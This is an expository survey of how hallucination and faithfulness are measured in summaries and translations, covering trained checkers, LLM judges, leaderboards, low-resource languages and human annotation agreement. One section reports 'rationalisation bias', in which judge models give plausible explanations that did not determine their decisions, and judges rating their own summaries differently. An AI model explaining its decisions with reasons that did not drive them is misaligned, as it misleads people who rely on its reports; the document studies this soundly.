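FactCC, AlignScore and MiniCheck all score whether a text supports a claim, but their training examples are quite different. QAFactEval combines several models trained for other tasks.

| Check | Training examples | Output |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Sentences from news articles, some paraphrased and others made false by software | A label for each claim: consistent or inconsistent |
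| QAFactEval | Questions and answers, plus human ratings of how well two answers match | An average score for how well answers from the source match the summary |
| AlignScore | Existing datasets for several tasks, including entailment, question answering and summarisation | A score from 0 to 1 |
| MiniCheck | Machine-written documents and claims, many of which need several sentences of evidence, plus human-labelled entailment examples | A probability that the document supports the claim |

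To train FactCC, its developers generated false claims by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing a negation. This required no manual labelling, but the resulting errors are simpler than many that models make. For example, none of them resembles a paraphrase that slightly exaggerates a finding. Katwe and colleagues note that a consistent-or-inconsistent label also doesn't show how serious an error is.

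AlignScore is trained on far more varied examples. It splits a long source into passages of a few hundred words and scores each summary sentence against every passage. Like SummaC, it then keeps the best score for each sentence and averages these scores. It can combine facts from neighbouring sentences, but not from opposite ends of a long document.

MiniCheck's developers generated training claims that need evidence from more than one sentence, then made unsupported examples by deleting one of the necessary sentences from the document. For example, the claim that a bakery "lasted about four years" becomes unsupported if the document no longer mentions when it closed, even though everything else about the bakery still matches. The 770-million-parameter version performed about as well as GPT-4 did in 2024, at roughly a four-hundredth of the cost.

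### Asking questions about the summary

QAFactEval picks out phrases in the summary and uses a model to write a question that each phrase answers. For example, it might take "2019" from "The bakery closed in 2019" and generate the question "When did the bakery close?" A second model answers the question from the source, giving "2023". A third model scores how well the two answers match, and QAFactEval averages the scores. It therefore has a good chance of detecting the wrong date that entity overlap misses.

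The questions come from the summary, whereas AskQE's come from the source text of a translation. Taking questions from the summary suits summarisation because it reveals additions without penalising omissions.

But a mistake in any step affects the result. A badly worded question can produce a mismatch even when the summary is right. The answering model also looks for a phrase to copy from the source. The source has no phrase that answers "How long was the bakery open?", so the check may wrongly mark "four years" as unsupported.

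### Splitting sentences into claims

A sentence can contain several claims, only one of which is wrong. "Ana Ruiz's bakery in Leeds, which opened in 2018, employed 12 people" makes at least four claims: Ruiz had a bakery, it was in Leeds, it opened in 2018 and it employed 12 people. Some checks first split such a sentence into claims, usually with a language model, then test each one against the source. If the source supports three of the four, the sentence might score 75%, or fail completely if the check requires every claim to be right.

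A check is very strict if it accepts a sentence only when it accepts every claim in it. If it accepts 95% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept only about 77% of supported sentences that contain five claims, since $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$.

Something like this seems to happen in GauntletScore, a commercial system. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), who tested the system in *GauntletScore*, founded the company that sells it. The system splits each text into parts and uses two commercial models to check them. It uses a third model unless the first two both rate the text as supported with high confidence, and it accepts a contradiction only if two models report it.

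GauntletScore correctly classified 15 multi-sentence news summaries that one of its models misclassified when given the whole summary at once. Eight of these required checking each sentence separately to find one wrong detail. On claims from Wikipedia, however, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for the same model alone. AI agents, rather than people, examined a sample of its errors and found that it had often rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial detail missing.

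### Language models as judges

Developers also prompt language models to judge whether the source supports each sentence of a summary, much as GEMBA-MQM prompts them to judge translations. They usually ask the models for an explanation too.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four such judges with human annotators. The summaries covered 150 documents, including news, medical papers, meetings and interviews, in English and in Chinese translation. The table gives the correlation between each judge's faithfulness scores and the annotators' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

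| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.55 | 0.41 |

These are only moderate correlations, and every judge did worse in Chinese. All four models date from 2024, so current judges may do considerably better. The annotators read Llama 3.1's arguments for and against each sentence before they decided. This could have biased the human labels towards Llama's judgements, yet Llama still had the lowest agreement with them.

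Judges also rated their own summaries differently than other judges did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own too high, and Llama 3.1 rated its own too low. This can distort a comparison whenever the same model writes some of the summaries and judges all of them.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reviews earlier work that found other biases. Depending on the model and the test, judges may favour text that is in a particular position, is longer, is more fluent but less accurate, or cites an authority. Some penalise expressions of uncertainty that people don't mind. This last bias could do harm in summaries of research, where dropping a "may" from the source makes the summary more confident and less faithful.

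### Rationalisation bias

Tapwal and colleagues studied whether irrelevant hints change a judge's decisions and explanations. They use the term "rationalisation bias" for cases where a judge gives plausible reasons that didn't determine its decision. In most of the experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary. Neither was better, but the researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarisation program.

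Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters acted as judges, under three sets of instructions:

- Direct: choose the better summary, or call a tie, and briefly explain.
- Criteria: consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing.
- Locked evidence: first write notes with quotations for each criterion, then score the summaries using only those notes, and only then choose.

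In one test, each judge chose between two summaries with misleading labels, then was given the correct labels. With direct instructions, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their decisions, although the text of the summaries stayed the same. The criteria hardly helped, with 76% to 82% of decisions changed. With locked evidence, the judges changed only 5% to 22%.

Part of this improvement comes from ties. When there were no labels, the judges with locked evidence called a tie on 82% to 94% of the equal pairs, while those with direct instructions almost never did, although they had the option. A judge that has called a tie has less reason to change its verdict. But a tie was the right answer for these pairs, so calling more of them is a real advantage.

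The researchers also padded one of the two summaries with repetition. This moved 4% to 11% of the direct decisions towards the padded summary, and 9% to 14% of those made with criteria, but at most 2% of those made with locked evidence. A more confident tone had similar effects. Surprisingly, the criteria made things worse, perhaps because they gave the judges more ways to justify a preference, for example by treating length as completeness.

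The experiments don't show how large the bias is in current leading models, which are far bigger than those tested, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The judges also compared two summaries for overall quality. A judge that checks one summary against its source doesn't choose between summaries, though a label or a confident tone could still influence it.

### A stress test on long documents

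A check should give about the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein tested this in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (November 2025), using human-written summaries of 260 science fiction stories, 351 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 100 sets of computer science papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens.

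GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways that were supposed to preserve its faithfulness, such as paraphrasing it, shortening it or inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. Six checks then scored the original and rewritten versions. Most of the checks can't process such long documents, so the software first found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and added the sentences around them. It took the best score for each summary sentence and averaged the results, much as SummaC does.

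The table gives average scores for the court judgments. Of the two checks that are new here, BARTScore measures the probability that a BART model assigns to the summary given the source, and UniEval is a model that answers questions about a text's quality.

| Check | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
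| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Scores differ so much between checks that a score means little without knowing which check produced it. People wrote all of these summaries, but SummaC-ZS scored those of court judgments at 0.38 and MiniCheck scored them at 0.84. Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's scores by 0.14 but hardly changed MiniCheck's. Adding a sentence copied from the source but unrelated to the rest of the summary raised the score from every check except MiniCheck.

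The negated summaries produced the largest drops. Mujahid and colleagues count this as a weakness of the checks, but that conclusion is doubtful. GPT-4o was meant to write logically equivalent negations, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but an entailment model classed 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary. In the printed example, the original states that neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite states that they do not. If many of the rewrites were false, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were correct, and the worrying results would be those for AlignScore and SummaC-Conv on the science papers, where each score fell by only 0.01.

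The amount of context also affected the scores. When the software added two neighbouring sentences on each side of the ones it had found, AlignScore's average for the court judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64, but SummaC-ZS's only from 0.36 to 0.39. This fits the bakery example, since a check that compares single sentences gains little from extra ones. Without human labels, nobody can tell whether the higher scores were more accurate.

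### Checks that work on one dataset and fail on another

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic checks with human labels. It covered answers to questions and replies in conversations rather than summaries, but several of the checks were the same kinds used for summaries. The table gives each check's average, lowest and highest agreement with people across five sets of outputs. Guessing would score about 0.5.

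| Check | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Five checks combined | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Q² (question answering) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Critic (entailment) | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Similarity to the source | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| UniEval's consistency score | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The exact ranking isn't reliable, because the scores for GPT-4 and Critic use a different measure of agreement from the rest. The range within each row is more informative. Critic did well on conversations like those in its training data but did no better than guessing on others. Only GPT-4 stayed clearly above 0.5 everywhere.

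The "mirage" in the paper's subtitle comes from two datasets in which most outputs were hallucinations. UniEval and the similarity measure labelled every output there as a hallucination, so they agreed with most of the human labels without distinguishing hallucinations from other outputs. Given this result, UniEval's steady scores in the stress test don't show that it is accurate.

The choice of check can change which model appears better. Kulkarni and colleagues scored outputs from 37 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters, and only the GPT-4 judge's scores improved consistently with model size. Some Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their similarity scores but improved their scores from GPT-4 and Critic. A comparison between models trained on more and fewer labels could mislead in the same way if one model writes vaguer summaries.

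### Accuracy on LLM-AggreFact

The main shared test for these checks is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims from 11 human-labelled datasets. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes it as a test of whether a model can tell if a document supports a claim. Two of the datasets are news summaries, and others cover meetings, interviews and answers to questions.

The score is balanced accuracy. For a detector of unsupported claims, this is the average of sensitivity, the share of real errors it flags, and specificity, the share of correct claims it leaves unflagged:

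$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity})$$

A detector that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, which average to a score of 50%, no better than guessing. Scoring detectors by this average prevents the kind of false success that UniEval had.

Average scores have risen slowly. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which once led the leaderboard. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists Qwen3-32B, a general open model, at 77.6%. In 2026, several companies released decision models, which answer a fixed question with probabilities instead of writing text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 78.6% for one of these. By mid-November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, set by Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max and matched by GauntletScore. The margin of error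 is about one point either way, so the top few systems are practically level.

Automatic checks with similar average scores can make very different errors. Hobbs and Hinson give separate figures for GauntletScore and for two of its decision models, which they don't name. The table shows the percentages for all 11 datasets and for the two sets of news summaries.

| | GauntletScore | Model A alone | Model B alone |
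|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all datasets | 77.2 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| Specificity, all datasets | 81.9 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Sensitivity, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 57.9 | 36.8 | 33.3 |
| Specificity, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 95.0 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| Sensitivity, XSum summaries | 85.0 | 75.1 | 62.3 |
| Specificity, XSum summaries | 64.9 | 76.5 | 84.9 |

On CNN/DailyMail, where summaries have several sentences, each decision model missed nearly two thirds of the unsupported summaries. There were only 57 of these, so this proportion is a rough estimate. On the one-sentence XSum summaries, GauntletScore found far more errors but also rejected about a third of the supported summaries.

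GauntletScore was also less accurate on long sources. Its balanced accuracy was 81.0% for documents under 200 words and 77.4% for those of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets also changes with length. The labels have been public for years, so any of the models may have seen them in training, and accuracy on new text could be lower.

### Error rates of current models

Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, asks models to summarise a private set of articles and publishes how often they hallucinate. Hobbs and Hinson quote its table from 22 October 2026, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Some older models hallucinated less than newer ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, against 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

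These rates come from Vectara's own detector, HHEM. Because existing detectors had limitations, the company's researchers built another check, FaithJudge, which they describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It shows a language model examples of hallucinations marked by people and asks it to judge new outputs. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 6.7% is close to its rate on the HHEM leaderboard, but GPT-4.1's rate of 11.9% is about twice its HHEM rate. The detector isn't the only difference between the leaderboards, since FaithJudge's also includes answers to questions and descriptions of data.

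False alarms can easily inflate rates this low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, and a detector has GauntletScore's average sensitivity and specificity. It would flag about 39 of the unfaithful summaries and about 172 of the 950 faithful ones. The measured rate would be 21%, although the true rate is 5%, and fewer than one in five flagged summaries would have a real error. HHEM may have far fewer false alarms on Vectara's articles, but even at a specificity of 95%, false alarms would add nearly 5 percentage points to the rate.

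Summary length also affects how many summaries contain an error. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of containing an error, about 10% of five-sentence summaries and 18% of ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one. A newer model that writes longer summaries could therefore have a higher error rate per summary without making more errors per sentence. Min and colleagues avoided this problem by having people label each sentence. In their English summaries, about 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences and 14% of GPT-4o's had errors, compared with 22% for a fine-tuned BART model.

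## Checking outputs in languages with few labelled examples

Detector errors are harder to rule out in languages with little data. A model trained on little text in a language is likely to make more mistakes in it, and the detector that counts them has usually been trained on little text in that language too. A high measured error rate could therefore come from the model, the detector or both, as these invented figures show.

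| Language | True error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 95% | 12.5% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 80% | 24% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 98% | 7.6% |

The model is equally faithful in languages A and B, but the detector's false alarms nearly double the measured error rate in B. The model makes twice as many errors in C as in A, but the detector misses most of them, so C has the lowest measured error rate of the three.

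Human judgements can help show whether models make more errors in a language or automatic judges detect errors less reliably. Min and colleagues compared summaries of the same documents in Chinese and English. People found errors in 22% of GPT-4o's Chinese sentences and 14% of its English ones, and in 17% and 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The automatic judges also agreed less with people in Chinese, so both the models and the judges did worse. Chinese has far more training text than most languages, and the gaps may be wider in languages with little.

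### Building mFACT from translated examples

Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, built a check called mFACT for summaries in Chinese, French, Hindi, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. It needs no human labels in those languages:

1. Score XSum's English training examples with four existing checks. QAFactEval and an entailment-based check called DAE look mainly for intrinsic errors. The other two look for extrinsic ones: ENFS counts names missing from the article, and EntFA compares how probable a name is with and without the article.
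2. Put the four scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them.
3. Label the highest-scoring examples faithful and the lowest-scoring ones hallucinated.
4. Translate both groups into the target language with Google Translate.
5. Train a small multilingual model to tell the two groups apart.

mFACT correctly classified 95% of the translated examples held back from training. A classifier trained only on the English examples got 64% right, because it rejected most of the faithful summaries. Both figures are probably far higher than they would be on ordinary summaries, since the test contained only the clearest cases and its labels came from the same four English checks.

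Another test compared mFACT with human preferences. Three native speakers chose the more faithful of two summaries for each of nine articles in each language. Their choices had a correlation of 0.45 with mFACT and 0.44 with the classifier trained only on English, so the large advantage from translation almost disappeared. With 54 articles and only fair agreement between the annotators, the test can't show which is better.

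Translation caused fewer bad labels than the English checks did. In 100 Chinese examples labelled faithful, Qiu and colleagues found 13 hallucinations, 9 due to wrong scores from the checks and 4 due to poor translation. Translation would probably cause a larger share of the bad labels in a language that Google translates badly.

### Cross-lingual transfer and hallucination

If a language has few labelled summaries, developers can first train a model on summaries in another language, which is called cross-lingual transfer. One method, MAD-X, adds small trainable parts called adapters to a pretrained model. One adapter learns a language from its Wikipedia, and another learns to summarise from labelled examples. To change languages, developers swap the language adapter and keep the summarising one.

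Qiu and colleagues tested whether transfer causes hallucination by treating English as the language with few labels, so that they could use the English checks. They trained some models only on 1,000 English XSum examples, and others first on BBC summaries in one of the six other languages, then on 1,000 English examples. They used both MAD-X and ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole model. Higher is better in every row except the one for missing names.

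| Measure | MAD-X, English only | MAD-X, transfer | Whole model, English only | Whole model, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
| DAE | 68.2 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 53.2 |
| QAFactEval | 34.4 | 33.9 | 63.5 | 31.0 |
| Names missing from the article (%) | 33.3 | 35.1 | 16.8 | 41.5 |
| EntFA | 87.6 | 87.9 | 95.1 | 83.0 |

With MAD-X, transfer improved ROUGE-1 by 0.7 points, slightly worsened three of the four faithfulness scores, and slightly improved the fourth. This is weak evidence that MAD-X itself increases hallucination. When the whole model was fine-tuned, the effects of transfer were much larger, and all four scores indicated more hallucination.

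Some of that larger effect may come from copying. A model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, with low ROUGE and few missing names, may still be copying much of the article, as PEGASUS did early in training. Annotators had found information that was not in the article in 27% of the extra French summaries and 43% of the Spanish ones, so transfer gave the model more labels but also more unsupported content to imitate. English is also an imperfect stand-in for a low-resource language, because pretraining had already included plenty of English text.

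Qiu and colleagues' remedy is to give unfaithful examples less weight. For a batch of $m$ examples, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i J_i$$

where $J_i$ is the usual loss on example $i$ and $z_i$ is its faithfulness score, from 0 to 1. An example with a score of 0.1 has a tenth of its normal influence, whereas filtering would remove it completely.

They tested this by transferring from English to the six other languages, with no labelled summaries in the target language. Compared with ordinary MAD-X, average ROUGE-1 rose from 24.8 to 25.4 and the average mFACT score from 33.1 to 34.3. The share of new word pairs also rose, from 26% to 35%, so the improvement didn't come from copying. The improvement is small, though, and both the weights and mFACT are based on the same English checks.

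Native speakers preferred the new summaries for faithfulness in all six languages, but the mFACT score for French had fallen from 38.7 to 36.8. Either mFACT scored the French summaries inaccurately or nine articles were too few to show the decline.

### Detector accuracy in Bengali and Urdu

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on four open models' answers to questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, counting wrong answers as hallucinations. Their best detectors were small classifiers that read the model's internal signals as it began to answer. For each language and type of question, they trained a classifier on about 2,000 answers.

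They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Random guessing scores 50%. The averages below are approximate because the paper gives percentage drops from English.

| Questions | Language | Model's accuracy | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | English | 77% | 79% |
| Capitals | Bengali | 28% | 74% |
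| Capitals | Urdu | 26% | 70% |
| Humanities, four options | English | 66% | 79% |
| Humanities, four options | Bengali | 42% | 62% |

On capitals, the models lost nearly two thirds of their accuracy, while the detector lost only a few points. Datta and colleagues suggest this is because the detector only has to classify an output as right or wrong, whereas the models have to pick each token from a large vocabulary.

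The humanities results are less encouraging than they look, because in Bengali the models and the detector each lost nearly 60% of their advantage over guessing. Guessing scores 25% on the questions and gives an AUROC of 50%.

The detectors also needed labels in the language being checked. When the researchers trained one version only on English answers about capitals, its AUROC fell to roughly 56% in Bengali and 52% in Urdu. Training on all five languages together gave 71% and 67%, close to the results from training on each language alone. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes another detector based on internal signals, which did worst in Amharic, a language in which the underlying models had little training data.

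These results apply only partly to translation and summarisation. Software can label 2,000 short answers by comparing them with known facts, but a person has to read a summary or translation to label it. A model may also be confident about a fact it adds to a summary, in which case its internal signals are of little use for detecting the addition. The *HalOmi* tests are more direct evidence for translation, and even the best detectors in those tests did worse in low-resource directions.

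### Hallucination rates in Icelandic

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) studied question answering based on a Wikipedia article, which is closer to summarisation. To make training data for their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, they had GPT-5-mini add plausible errors to correct answers and mark the changes. They then trained a classifier for each language to flag unsupported tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one flagged token.

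| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito 32B | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito 70B | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Thoresen and Smart warn that false positives may inflate the error rates, especially in languages with less data. Their classifiers were about 90% accurate in both Danish and German, so the higher Danish rates probably mean that the models made more errors in Danish, at least if accuracy on artificial errors is a good guide to accuracy on real ones. They don't report the classifier's accuracy for Icelandic, where it matters most.

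They also warn that software splits words from low-resource languages into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to flag an answer wrongly. Twice as many tokens could roughly double the share of wrongly flagged answers, but that is unlikely to explain Icelandic rates at least six times the English ones.

High rates in Icelandic are compatible with Datta and colleagues' stable AUROC scores. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector can score well and still flag too many answers if its cutoff is wrong for the language. The Icelandic rates are weak evidence about summaries, because summaries combine and reword facts, while the correct answers here appear word for word in the article. A translation check would also have to compare text in two languages.

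### Choosing a check

Training a detector on translated data, as with mFACT, works only if the translations are good enough to preserve the labels. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) machine-translated human-labelled English summaries into five languages but left out Hindi because the translations were poor. For a language like Dinka, many examples labelled faithful might no longer be faithful after translation.

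They had more success training a language model as a judge on English alone. The model made unfaithful examples by rewriting articles to contradict the originals, then summarising the rewritten versions. After this training, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 improved from 69% to 81% balanced accuracy on human-labelled Hindi answers. Datta and colleagues' English-only detector may have failed because internal signals differ between languages, whereas Gemma compares two texts and could already read some Hindi. This approach would fail in a language the model can't read.

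Another option is to translate the material into English before checking it. Alfano and colleagues tried this with four models. In German, French and Spanish, it lowered balanced accuracy in 9 of 12 cases, by up to 5.4 points. In Hindi, it raised accuracy for all four models, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. Translation may therefore help when the judge performs poorly in a language but a good translation system exists for it.

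Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, got worse results when machine translations involving African languages were translated into English before being judged. Four judges' scores had correlations of 0.24 to 0.33 with human ratings when they translated the output first, compared with 0.33 to 0.41 when they read the original output with instructions in English. Translating can introduce a wrong number or hide a real mistake, and if the system invents its translation, the check has nothing useful to compare.

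Prompting a multilingual judge directly is simpler, but its scores can depend heavily on the prompt. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions into Yoruba, the average score Aya Expanse gave the same outputs fell by 2.2 points on a five-point scale, while Gemma 3's rose by 0.8. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor wording may explain part of these changes.

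Agreement with people can also be low in languages with many speakers. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, collected human ratings in six Indian languages. The best judge's scores for the faithfulness of summaries had a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ratings, about the same as the best version of ROUGE. Two native speakers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.45 to 0.85, depending on the language, after the researchers removed the examples on which the speakers disagreed most.

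*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used such judges. It cites evidence that GPT-4 tends to give higher scores than people do when human opinions differ, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. A lenient judge would miss errors, as in language C above. Eight of the 33 papers never compared their judge with human or other trusted labels, and three of these evaluated outputs in low-resource languages.

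The review recommends having people check at least a small sample in each language. A small sample is rarely enough to train a detector, but it can test one, and developers can also use the measured sensitivity and specificity to correct the error rate it gives. The main weakness is that measurements from a small sample are imprecise. If 200 outputs contain 10 errors and the detector finds 7, its sensitivity could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. If they contain 80 errors and it finds 56, the range narrows to about 60% to 80%. A small sample can therefore measure sensitivity more precisely in a language where the model often fails, provided people who read that language are available to check the outputs.

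## Human evaluation of translations and summaries

People who check outputs also miss errors, and they often disagree about what counts as an error. How well they do depends on their skill, time and instructions. Many researchers skip human evaluation. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from 2025 conferences and found none in 55 of them.

### Three ways to score a translation

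The simplest method is direct assessment. An annotator reads the source and the translation, then gives the translation a single score from 0 to 100 without recording specific errors.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator marks each error and gives it a type, such as mistranslation, omission, addition or grammar. The annotator also calls it major if it could mislead or confuse the reader, and minor if it only makes the text less clear or pleasant. Software then calculates the score, where lower is better:

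$$\mathrm{MQM} = 5M + m + 0.1\,p$$

Here $M$ is the number of major errors, $m$ the number of minor ones and $p$ the number of punctuation errors.

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors and their severity but not their types, which saves time. They then choose a score from 0 to 100, as in direct assessment.

Suppose a leaflet should read "Do not take more than two tablets a day. Swallow them whole with water. Ask your doctor if the pain does not go away." Two systems translate it like this:

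- System A: "Do not take more than ten tablets a day. Swallow them whole with water. Ask your doctor if the pain does not go away."
- System B: "More than two tablets a day do not take. Swallow they whole with a water. Ask to your doctor if the pain go not away"

The direct and ESA scores in the table are invented.

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | 80 | 55 |
| MQM (lower is better) | 5.0 (one major error) | 5.1 (five minor errors and a missing full stop) |
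| ESA | 40 (one major error) | 75 (six minor errors) |

MQM gives the wrong dose the same weight as five clumsy phrases, and the missing full stop makes the safe translation score slightly worse than the one with the wrong dose. Direct assessment can be even less accurate if fluent English impresses the annotator. ESA should rank the two translations correctly if annotators follow the instructions. In the version that Almaghout and colleagues gave to language models, a translation with major mistakes scores between 6 and 66, and one with only minor mistakes scores between 67 and 94.

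MQM's error types are more useful for measuring faithfulness than its total score. A researcher can count only mistranslations, additions and omissions, which gives System A a score of 5 and System B a score of 0. ESA data can't be sorted by error type. Almaghout and colleagues' version of MQM also has a "non-translation" type for text that is garbled or unrelated to the source, which would cover most detached hallucinations.

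### Krippendorff's alpha

If two annotators give nearly every translation a score between 80 and 90, their scores will be close even if neither has read the source. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this kind of agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference across all pairs of scores in the set. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

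In this invented case, two annotators score two sets of four translations.

| | Mixed quality | All fairly good |
|---|---|---|
| First translation | 90 and 80 | 90 and 80 |
| Second translation | 70 and 90 | 70 and 90 |
| Third translation | 60 and 40 | 100 and 80 |
| Fourth translation | 20 and 30 | 80 and 90 |
| $D_o$ | 250 | 250 |
| $D_e$ | 1,486 | 171 |
| Alpha | 0.83 | −0.46 |

The annotators differ by 10 or 20 points on every translation in both sets. They still clearly separate good translations from bad ones in the set of mixed quality, but when all the translations are fairly good, the same differences are too large to show which is best. A low alpha can therefore mean that the annotators were careless or that the translations were similar, and the second explanation becomes more likely as systems improve.

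Researchers often treat 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports even tentative conclusions. Almaghout and colleagues suspect this threshold is unrealistic for a task as subjective as judging translations.

### Agreement between people and language models

Almaghout and colleagues compared people with each other and with four language models on three collections. The first has MQM labels from WMT23 for English–German and Chinese–English. The second is their own set of web texts, with MQM labels for 70 language pairs. The third has ESA labels from WMT25 for 14 pairs.

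The table shows agreement on marked errors as F1 scores from 0 to 100. The first number in each cell is the agreement between two people, and the second is the agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash and a person. In the first row, two marks match if they overlap by at least one character, regardless of error type or severity.

| | WMT23 | 70 language pairs | WMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 51 / 43 | 36 / 33 | 45 / 30 |
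| Major errors | 45 / 43 | 20 / 24 | 32 / 22 |
| Minor errors | 33 / 17 | 27 / 19 | 23 / 15 |
| Omissions | 36 / 30 | 24 / 20 | 20 / 15 |
| Additions | 26 / 21 | 18 / 13 | no types |
| Garbled or unrelated text | 17 / 0 | 5 / 9 | no types |
| Passages without errors | 10 / 12 | 18 / 15 | 47 / 37 |

Annotators agreed even less about omissions and additions in the 70 language pairs than on WMT23. Agreement on garbled or unrelated text was also surprisingly low, since these should be the easiest errors to recognise. Such text is rare, so a few disagreements can lower F1 a lot. One annotator may also mark several mistranslations where another labels the whole passage as garbled or unrelated.

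Alpha for the overall scores was below 0.667 for nearly every language pair. The exceptions in the 70-pair collection included translation into English from Russian and from both written forms of Chinese. Annotators agreed least on pairs that did not include English. Almaghout and colleagues describe these as mostly low-resource pairs, although the ones they tested join languages such as German, Italian and Japanese, which have plenty of text. The low agreement may be due to difficulty finding qualified annotators rather than a shortage of data in either language.

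Maasai, from WMT25, is a clearer example of a language with little data. Annotators marked mostly the same characters as wrong, but the agreement between their scores (alpha) was very low. They often marked whole passages as wrong, so alpha was probably low because the translations varied little in quality.

The models' results depended heavily on the collection. In the 70-pair collection, Gemini agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 25 pairs, and significantly worse in 7. Most of the 25 didn't involve English, and people agreed poorly in those pairs, so this is weak evidence that Gemini can replace people. On WMT25, where Almaghout and colleagues tested 44 combinations of language pair and type of text, Gemini did significantly better in 8 and worse in 20. The other three models did better than people less often than Gemini there, and worse more often.

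The models failed most clearly when scoring translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The annotators gave these a score of zero, as instructed, and their agreement with each other was high (alpha above 0.90). The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, so their agreement with the annotators was worse than chance.

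A language model can also help find bad human labels. In Hindi and Thai, the two rounds of human annotation agreed with each other at about chance level or below, while Gemini's labels matched one round much better than the other. This suggests something went wrong in the round that matched less well, though only a further human check could confirm it.

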